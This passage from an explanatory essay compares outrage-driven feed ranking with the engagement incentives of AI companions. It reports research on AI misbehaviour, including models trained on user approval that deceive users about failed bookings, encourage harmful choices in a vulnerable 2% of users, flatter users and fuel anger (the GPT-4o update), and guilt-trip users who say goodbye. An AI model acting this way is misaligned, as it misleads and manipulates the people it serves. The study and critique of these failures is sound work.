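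But those checks mostly targeted clickbait and ad-filled pages, and outrage may work differently. Clickbait disappoints people as soon as they click, whereas someone who enjoys arguing about bus drivers may come back every evening to do it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, rather than because they are satisfied. The closest evidence on anger comes from Facebook, where activity didn't fall when the company cut the angry emoji's weight to zero. In 2021 Facebook went further and stopped counting predicted comments or shares when ranking political posts.

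### Five rankers on three platforms

The largest test of calmer rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants were Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A browser extension sent the first few dozen posts in each feed to the researchers' server, which returned them unchanged to a control group of 2,729 people. Everyone else got one of five rankers:

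- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that a classifier judged to be compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same, and also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that upset political expectations, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
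- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows the change each ranker made relative to the control group. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
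|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Pooled, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | −0.20† | +0.32† |

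The polarisation index combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. It fell by 0.027 SD overall. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, but this just missed significance. People seem to have warmed slightly to the other party and cooled slightly towards their own. Two rankers had significant effects individually, but there wasn't enough evidence to conclude that they worked better than the other three.

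Wellbeing didn't change (−0.003 SD), and neither did answers to an in-feed question about whether the platform was making people feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". Few people answered that question, and it combined three emotions, so it is weak evidence about outrage and even weaker evidence about despair.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences when asked whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something that upset them. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that this may be because the team never tested the rankers on users beforehand, or because news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". The researchers had registered ten main outcomes, and by a rough calculation from their published standard errors, a strict correction for ten tests would leave the worse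 experiences significant but not the headline fall in polarisation.

### What it cost the platforms

The changes in time were small in minutes but larger as a share of use, because participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, three on X and just under two on Reddit. Time on Facebook fell by about 7% and on Reddit by about 11%, while time on X rose by about 11%. Across all three platforms, time fell by about 2%, which was not statistically significant. The paper's subtitle describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is fair for the total and for X but perhaps not for Facebook.

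The pooled time figures may not describe all five rankers, because they match the paper's separate figures for the two that only reordered posts almost to the third decimal place. A plain average of the five rankers' figures gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and +0.13 for X. The extension also couldn't measure time on phones, where people may have spent some of the missing minutes.

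Nobody knows why X gained, as the team acknowledges. X's own ranking may not have been very good at keeping these people on the site. If so, X could have had a calmer feed and more use at the same time.

### One and a half degrees for everyone

A change of 0.027 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the growth of affective polarisation in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, and conclude that the new feeds reversed two and a half years of growth. The comparison is more reasonable here than for the much shorter reranking experiment on X, because participants had used the new feeds for roughly three to four months by the final survey. But only 3,739 people took that survey, and nobody checked what happened after the feeds went back to normal.

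Across a whole population, the effect would be modest. If thermometer gaps followed a bell curve with the averages in this study, about 16 people in 100 would have a gap of more than 75 degrees. Narrowing everyone's gap by 1.5 degrees would reduce that to about 15.

The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, because it would reach phones, calmer users would share calmer posts, and politicians and journalists would write for the new formula. That is plausible, and the change in what politicians and journalists write could matter most. But that change could also go wrong, because writers could learn to sound compassionate to a classifier, just as BuzzFeed and the Polish party adapted to Facebook's last attempt to promote meaningful conversation.

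If tiny effects matter when they reach everybody, so do the slightly worse experiences. A ranking like this seems worth having where users and the platform lose almost nothing by it, but it won't cure polarisation. The industry has also learned to expect small effects. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 SD. Platforms have had more success with narrow goals, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

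### Bridging: the lower of two scores

Bridging-based ranking favours posts valued by people who usually disagree. Diverse Approval used a language model to rate each post from 1 to 5, once for an average Republican and once for an average Democrat, and took the lower rating as the post's score. Posts needed a score of at least 3 to qualify.

Suppose passengers and bus drivers rate three posts about the buses.

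| Post | Passengers | Drivers | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drivers leave early on purpose" | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| A plain notice about the new timetable | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A furious post about the company scrapping the last bus | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |

The accusation against the drivers has a higher average rating than the timetable, but it has the lowest bridging score because no amount of enthusiasm among passengers can make up for the drivers' dislike. The angriest post has the highest bridging score because both groups are angry with the same company.

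Real systems can use people's ratings instead of a model's guesses. X's Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections under posts, favours notes that people on both sides of a dispute find helpful. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes Sparkable, a small non-profit network that promotes posts rated highly by users who have disagreed about other things. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher in quality than those that appealed to one side.

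There is less evidence that bridging changes how people feel about each other. Of the five rankers Stray and colleagues tested, only Diverse Approval scored posts by predicted approval from both Republicans and Democrats. Its effect on polarisation was the smallest of the five and not significant, and it cut time on X by about a sixth. The two rankers with "bridging" in their names looked for qualities in the text, such as respect and curiosity, rather than approval from both sides. The team never systematically checked the model's predictions of what each side would approve of, so Diverse Approval may have been a poor test of bridging.

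The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports more encouraging results from a controlled online experiment. In it, 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. A feed of posts popular with the reader's own side left people with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet participants rated such feeds as more insightful. Asking people which feed they prefer won't reveal this problem if they feel better informed by the feed that misleads them.

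### Nineteen sliders

Another approach ranks posts by what users say they care about. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave people a slider for each of 19 values, running from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The ranking formula has the same shape as X's, but it uses values in place of predicted reactions:

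score = Σ (slider setting × strength of the value in the post)

Suppose a passenger sets caring to 1, power to −0.5 and leaves the rest at 0. A post about a driver who waited for an elderly man, rated 5 for caring, scores 5. A boast about getting a driver sacked, rated 4 for power, scores −2 and ranks lower in the feed.

The researchers tested whether people could notice the difference by showing them their new feed beside X's and asking which was which. When the new feed favoured one of a participant's most important values, people identified it 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, people who had moved a single slider recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time, and those who had moved several did so about 62% of the time. The new order was almost unrelated to X's (a rank correlation of 0.06).

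People can recognise a feed without wanting it. These were single sessions, so they can't show whether anyone would have kept using the feed or spent less time on it. Anger isn't among the 19 values, and a passenger who gave fairness more weight might well get a feed full of furious posts about injustice.

People also find it hard to describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal Bluesky feed in writing. Some then had an interview with a language model, which raised questions they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm they would accept in a humorous feed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one based on their first description, and 29% liked it less. People who revised their descriptions without an interview were split almost evenly.

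### Surveys and buttons

Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, warns that careless ranking can bring up the "car crash we can't look away from", Social Media Today reports. Platforms could ask people afterwards whether they were glad to have seen a post, but getting enough answers is difficult. If a platform attached a question to one post in 10,000 and one person in ten replied, someone who sees 300 posts a day would answer about once a year.

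Platforms train a model on the few survey answers they get and use it to predict everyone else's. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation. The models are also more accurate on some subjects than others. Surveys still have one advantage over likes and replies, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. The 20 enthusiasts who shared the remark about bus drivers in the earlier example would have no more influence than any other 20 people.

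Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Cunningham and colleagues report that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. People also give generous ratings, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used survey predictions in ranking. Several said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this link. Meta has since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which reports that a model trained on survey answers improved engagement, retention and satisfaction with its short videos. According to Social Media Today, the new system raised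 the share of Meta's recommendations that matched people's true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%.

This is the company's own account of its product, but it does show that a platform can find commercial reasons to ask people what they want. It is unclear whether asking them helps with despair. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) quotes the survey question as "How well does this video match your interests?" A depressed teenager could truthfully answer "very well" about a video on self-harm, but might respond differently if asked "Are you glad you saw this?"

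Buttons such as "show me less of this" are always available, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any control beyond following accounts. Defaults have a much larger effect: according to internal Meta figures from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Even rare complaints can still improve a ranking model. When Facebook used them to predict which posts a person would dislike, people rated their feeds as slightly more worth their time, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Organised groups can abuse these buttons, so platforms limit how much any one person's complaints count.

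### Who decides what is toxic?

Most of these designs need a person or a model to judge which posts are toxic or valuable. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly rewarded long comments, and one for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. Such mistakes can most harm people who are already targets of abuse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite cases where platforms treated posts by members of minority groups as hate speech when they had repeated racist language to condemn it.

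Surveys don't settle the matter, because whoever writes the questions can influence the result. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a company can experiment with wording until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have said the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

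Defenders of redesign reply that engagement ranking involves judgements too, since people at X chose the weight on replies. Somebody does have to choose, but that doesn't mean one company should choose for everyone. Bluesky lets users pick from feeds built by different people, and several of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's researchers are now building some for it. This answers more of the objection but not all of it, because if users treat feeds as they treated like counts, most will keep the default, and whoever sets it will decide for them.

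A second worry is that calmer ranking would bury anger that people ought to hear. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic subtracts points for moral outrage, so it would have pushed down many posts about the passenger dragged off the United Airlines plane. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. Their results suggest that ranking outrage lower may not be necessary, since Add News reduced polarisation by as much without lowering any posts for their tone.

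Bridging works well for anger that both sides share, like the post about the last bus, but badly for a minority's complaint against a majority. In 1960, a post condemning segregation would have scored very low if white southerners had been one of the two groups. A platform could reduce this problem by applying bridging only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, but the complaint would still reach few new people.

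A feed can limit how often each account appears without judging content. If one campaigner posts 30 times in a day and 29 other people post once each, she takes up just over half of a chronological feed. With a limit of two posts per account, her share falls to about 6%, whatever the tone of her posts. Brady's Bluesky feed gave less weight to extreme political users, but it also judged content, using a classifier to find toxic political posts. A strict limit would treat a bus company's service alerts the same as a rant, and it would do nothing about a furious post from someone who writes once a month.

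### Feeds without opponents

People who choose their own feeds may end up seeing less from those they disagree with, as happened when Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from users' stated preferences. Personalised engagement ranking carries a similar risk. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment that compared a single click-based ranking for everyone with a personalised one that also gave heavy weight to what readers highlighted. Under the personalised ranking, clicks on extreme content from readers' own side rose by about 20%, and clicks on centrist news fell by 15–20%. Because the experiment changed both the personalisation and the weight given to highlights, personalisation may not explain the whole effect.

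Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people adjust their feeds only within limits. For example, a user could reduce how much their feed expresses tradition, but not below the level that a set share of all users see. Another option is to add posts that express opposing values but that people on both sides appreciate. Users may not like either approach. Challenging Stereotypes, which put surprising political posts into people's feeds, caused one of the two clearest declines in reported experiences, and users might well have switched it off if they could.

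## Do AI companions have the same incentive?

A social media feed can only rank existing posts, but an AI companion writes a new reply each time, based on what the user has just said and sometimes on earlier conversations. If a passenger is furious with her bus company, a feed can show her the most similar complaints from other people, whereas a companion can respond directly to what happened to her.

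Social media and AI companion companies can still learn from similar signals. A feed records likes, replies and viewing time. A companion app can record thumbs up and thumbs down, how long a conversation lasts and whether the user comes back the next day. Either record can mislead a company about what users want, just as a party guest may keep eating potato chips they would rather not eat. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that feeds can't solve this problem by predicting behaviour more accurately, and the same would apply to a companion tuned on behaviour.

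### How a reaction becomes a reward

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, has been unusually open about its methods. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The models are long out of date, but the method is easy to follow.

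Chai took 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and labelled the replies automatically. In the most successful version, a reply counted as good if the user then sent at least two more messages and didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. Chai trained a second, smaller model, called a reward model, to estimate the chance that a new reply would meet this test. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

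Suppose the student who failed his exam opens such an app at midnight. One draft tells him a single exam rarely decides anything and suggests texting a friend and getting some sleep. Another tells him nobody else understands what he is going through and asks him to describe it. If the first draft has a 40% chance of meeting Chai's test and the second has 75%, the app sends the second. The student writes more about how hopeless he feels, and the next four drafts respond to that.

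The percentages are invented, but the problem comes from the label. If the student had received the first reply, taken its advice and gone to bed, Chai's system would have recorded a failure because the conversation ended. It records the same label whether someone leaves because he feels better or because he is bored.

Chai's reward model only chose between drafts, whereas reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves, much as X's weights shape a feed.

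In an invented example, the reward is a weighted sum of two signals, one measuring a reply's quality and the other measuring how much users like it. A small change in the weights can be enough to favour flattery.

| Reply | Quality | User approval | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

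Training favours the honest reply under the first pair of weights and the flattering reply under the second, though nobody has decided that flattery is better.

A reply that deepens a user's emotional state could score well. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that affirming replies tend to do well when people judge them on the spot, so a model learns to endorse an upset person's beliefs when only sympathy was called for. If a student writes at midnight that his life is over because of an exam, he might give a thumbs up to a reply that sympathises with him about how hard the exam was, or to one that agrees his life is over.

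### Longer chats and returning users

Chai compared three reward models over thirty days, giving each to a separate group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
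| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would have raised that to about 13%.

The reward model that increased conversation length the most was the least effective at bringing users back. This fits the results from YouTube and Facebook, where low-quality content raised activity only in the short run. A companion company that cares about retention therefore has a reason not to maximise the time users spend in conversation.

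The tests don't show that Chai's users became more dependent or more unhappy, because the company measured neither. They also don't show that the winning replies were manipulative. The underlying chatbot was weak by today's standards, and much of the gain may have come from filtering out replies that made no sense. Chai's experiments with star ratings support this explanation, since avoiding one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations more than seeking four-star ones. The paper is also unfinished, with the letter X in place of some figures.

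### Two users in a hundred

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked directly for manipulation. Micah Carroll had also worked on the 2023 audit of Twitter's feed. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. The simulated users rated conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers trained Llama on those ratings, then repeated the process.

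In one setting, users told the model about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme.

This result is unsurprising because the researchers had designed the users to reward bad behaviour. They then made only some of the users in the first setting easy to exploit. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as before training.

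The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even until they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's test scores. Filtering out harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking task, however, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying but talked users out of their trips instead, for example by complaining about the weather in New York.

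The users were simulated, and real people presumably give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings less often and less consistently. The researchers also marked some users as gullible in the descriptions, although they got similar results when they didn't tell the model this. The experiment shows that training on approval can single out a vulnerable minority, but not how often commercial training does so. It also shows why a company's averages are weak reassurance, since they would look fine even if one user in fifty were getting terrible advice.

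### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The table of honest and flattering replies shows this shift in weights, though OpenAI hasn't published its actual figures. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

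User reactions also influenced which version of ChatGPT OpenAI released. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI tried several candidates on small groups of users. Users preferred the replies of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it despite this concern and without a specific test for sycophancy.

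Return visits can influence which AI companion a company releases, even if they are never a reward in training. A company can't easily tell which of a hundred replies brought someone back the next day, but it can easily count how many people return to each of five finished models. It could remove every thumbs up from its training data and still pick the model with the highest return rate.

Users had mixed reactions to flattery, however. Many complained within a day or two, including one who had asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. But chief executive Sam Altman said the version OpenAI went back to was also too sycophantic. When the company replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August, so many people objected that it restored the old model for paying subscribers.

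User feedback contributed a lot to GPT-4o's popularity from the start. Sam Schechner and colleagues reported this in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. One person who worked on it described the effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump".

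### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companions respond when a user tries to leave. They held 200 short conversations with each of six apps, said goodbye and classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, tempted the user with a reason to stay or ignored the goodbye.

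| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried advertising |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The most common tactic was also the mildest, a remark such as "You're leaving already?", which a host might make out of politeness. Others were much stranger, including "I exist solely for you" and a character grabbing the user by the arm.

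The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got a randomly assigned reply. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer, for 42 to 63 seconds. The "one more thing" reply worked just as well in another experiment when the earlier chat had lasted only five minutes.

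The teaser made people curious, and the pushier replies made some angry enough to answer back. They kept writing for these reasons, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. This is a problem for Chai's assumption that people keep talking because they like the replies. The pushier replies are also the nearest thing in this evidence to rage bait, except that the anger is at the companion itself. They produced more messages but not more time in the conversation, which suggests short, irritated answers.

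Clingy replies may drive customers away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 70 after "Please don't leave, I need you!", but only 43 after the teaser. A company that tracked cancellations might drop the pleading and keep the teaser. But the participants were reacting to an imaginary app, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might find the pleading touching.

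The audit can't show that any company trained its companion to do this. The behaviour could also come from role-play, which several of these apps offer, or from the human dialogue and fiction that language models learn from, in which people often protest when someone leaves. Chai, the company that published its work on longer conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes Flourish's lack of such manipulation as a sign that it is a design choice. Flourish does show that a companion can work without manipulation, but the other companies may have failed to prevent it rather than chosen it.

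Later work mostly adds examples rather than replications. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes chatbots that act as if they had an emotional stake in the relationship, including one that invoked "the love that we shared". By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. People assigned to a companion may differ from those who look for one, but the trial is a good reason not to assume that companions are unusually addictive.

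### One reader and no opponents

Flattery and clinging are different failures from the ones critics of feeds usually describe. A private conversation with a companion lacks much of what rewards anger in a feed, because nobody else can like the reply and no rival group sees it. Creators also matter less, although some apps let users publish characters for others to talk to.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that did have an audience and a competitor. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the models on the winning versions. In the election task, training made the models more likely to use phrases such as "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The share of messages with populist language rose from about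 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Engagement rose by 7.5%, which means that the trained model won 57.5% of its contests instead of half. Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. Another language model labelled the posts, and the only test on real people used sales pitches. The study is therefore modest evidence that competing for an audience makes a model more divisive, and it provides little evidence about companions, which mostly don't compete in this way.

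A companion can still make someone angrier by agreeing with her, without showing her an opponent. A feed might show the furious passenger a bus driver's smug post, while a companion might tell her that she is right and that the company despises its passengers. OpenAI's phrase "fueling anger" suggests that the withdrawn GPT-4o sometimes did something like this.

Despair may also produce more engagement in a private chat than in a feed, where people tend to share sad posts less than angry ones. A sad person may type for hours to a companion that keeps asking questions, and a system like Chai's would count every answer as a success. None of these studies compared how long angry and despairing people keep talking, so this is a guess.

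### Subscriptions and advertisements

A platform funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer, but a subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long she chats, and the company has to pay for the computing power behind every reply. Suppose the fee is $10 and an hour of chat costs the company 20 cents. The company makes $9 a month from someone who chats for 5 hours and $2 from someone who chats for 40. But if the first cancels after a month and the second stays for a year, the company makes $24 in total from the second and only $9 from the first.

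Subscriptions reward a company for keeping customers more than for keeping them talking. This can be a healthier incentive, since people renew things they find useful. But they may also renew because cancelling would feel like abandoning a friend, and the company could not tell from its accounts why they renewed.

Many companies mix the two models. All five apps with manipulative goodbyes sold premium extras, and three also carried advertising. The apps with advertising had both the highest and the lowest rates of these goodbyes, so advertising alone doesn't explain the pattern. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) finds that companion platforms are developing ways to charge for interaction itself, such as limits on how much users can chat. Longer conversations can then bring in more money even without advertising.

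OpenAI is also moving towards a mix of income sources. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents advertising as a further source of income and cites record numbers of daily and weekly users. However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the rate at which subscribers leave "remains a challenge".

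### What OpenAI says it optimises

OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. It added that less time in the product was often a sign that the product had worked, and that ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions.

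In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. The denial therefore covers time spent but not whether users return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months later the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December 2025 Altman asked for "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

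None of this proves the denial false. A company can ignore how many minutes people spend and still work hard to bring them back every day. Daily return is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT helps someone who uses it to check spreadsheets, but much weaker evidence that it helps someone who uses it as their only confidant. Chai was blunter in 2023, when it called retention the "overall metric that commercial entities will often aim to optimise".

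Outsiders could check such statements if companies published their reward signals and weights, as X has done for its feed. Records of past launches would probably be more informative. If a company often chose the candidate that fewer people returned to, because experts or users asked later preferred it, that would be strong evidence that retention doesn't decide which model is launched. With HH, OpenAI launched the candidate that more people returned to, but that is one case, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good.

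A company could also randomly give some users a model trained without user feedback, follow everyone for several months and ask whether they were glad of the time they had spent with the model. Researchers could repeat the goodbye audit after every major update, and they wouldn't need a company's permission. But scripted conversations with an average user would miss a model that behaves badly with only two people in a hundred. To find such cases, researchers would need real conversations from vulnerable people who had agreed to share them.

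## Which lessons from feeds carry over to AI companions?

A reward signal can lead a company to keep people talking, but it doesn't show how the conversations affect them. The evidence on those effects depends heavily on when researchers measure them. A companion can make a lonely person feel better within minutes, but there is much less evidence that a month of daily conversation leaves them better off. Feeds raised a similar problem, and some of what researchers learned from them applies to companions too, while other lessons don't carry over because a private chat has no audience.

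### Relief in the moment

Julian De Freitas, who led the study of companions' replies to a goodbye, has also produced some of the best evidence in favour of companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt before and after a single session. Talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, a companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. People benefited more than they had predicted, apparently because the companion made them feel heard.

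A two-week experiment was less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes 296 first-semester students who each day texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the paired students had first met briefly in person, which may have favoured the humans. That review also cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved college students' wellbeing compared with students without it.

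These results needn't conflict. A conversation can lift someone's mood for an evening without changing how lonely they are at the end of two weeks. Similarly, the reranking experiment on X changed how angry people felt in the moment, but not detectably in the later survey.

### A month of daily conversation

In a trial run by MIT and OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned them to type or to use one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain either change.

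Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Those who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence. People who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded with heavier use.

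The study didn't assign people to talk to ChatGPT for longer, though, so something else could explain both longer use and greater loneliness. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth, and he may well talk to ChatGPT more in between. The randomised comparisons showed smaller differences. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also slightly less dependent.

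*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial in which 2,028 adults had a short conversation every weekday for four weeks with one of five versions of the same model, which differed in warmth. The versions ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", which meant joking, claiming to have feelings and taking an interest in the friendship. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points.

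By contrast, people with a warm version became more attached. They reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points more on average), and the difference grew over the month. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health or social lives. People found a moderately warm version most attractive, and the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level.

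Kirk and colleagues say 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, because they liked the chatbot less over time but missed it more. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access, and people can be sorry that something is ending even if it bores them.

### Following people for a year

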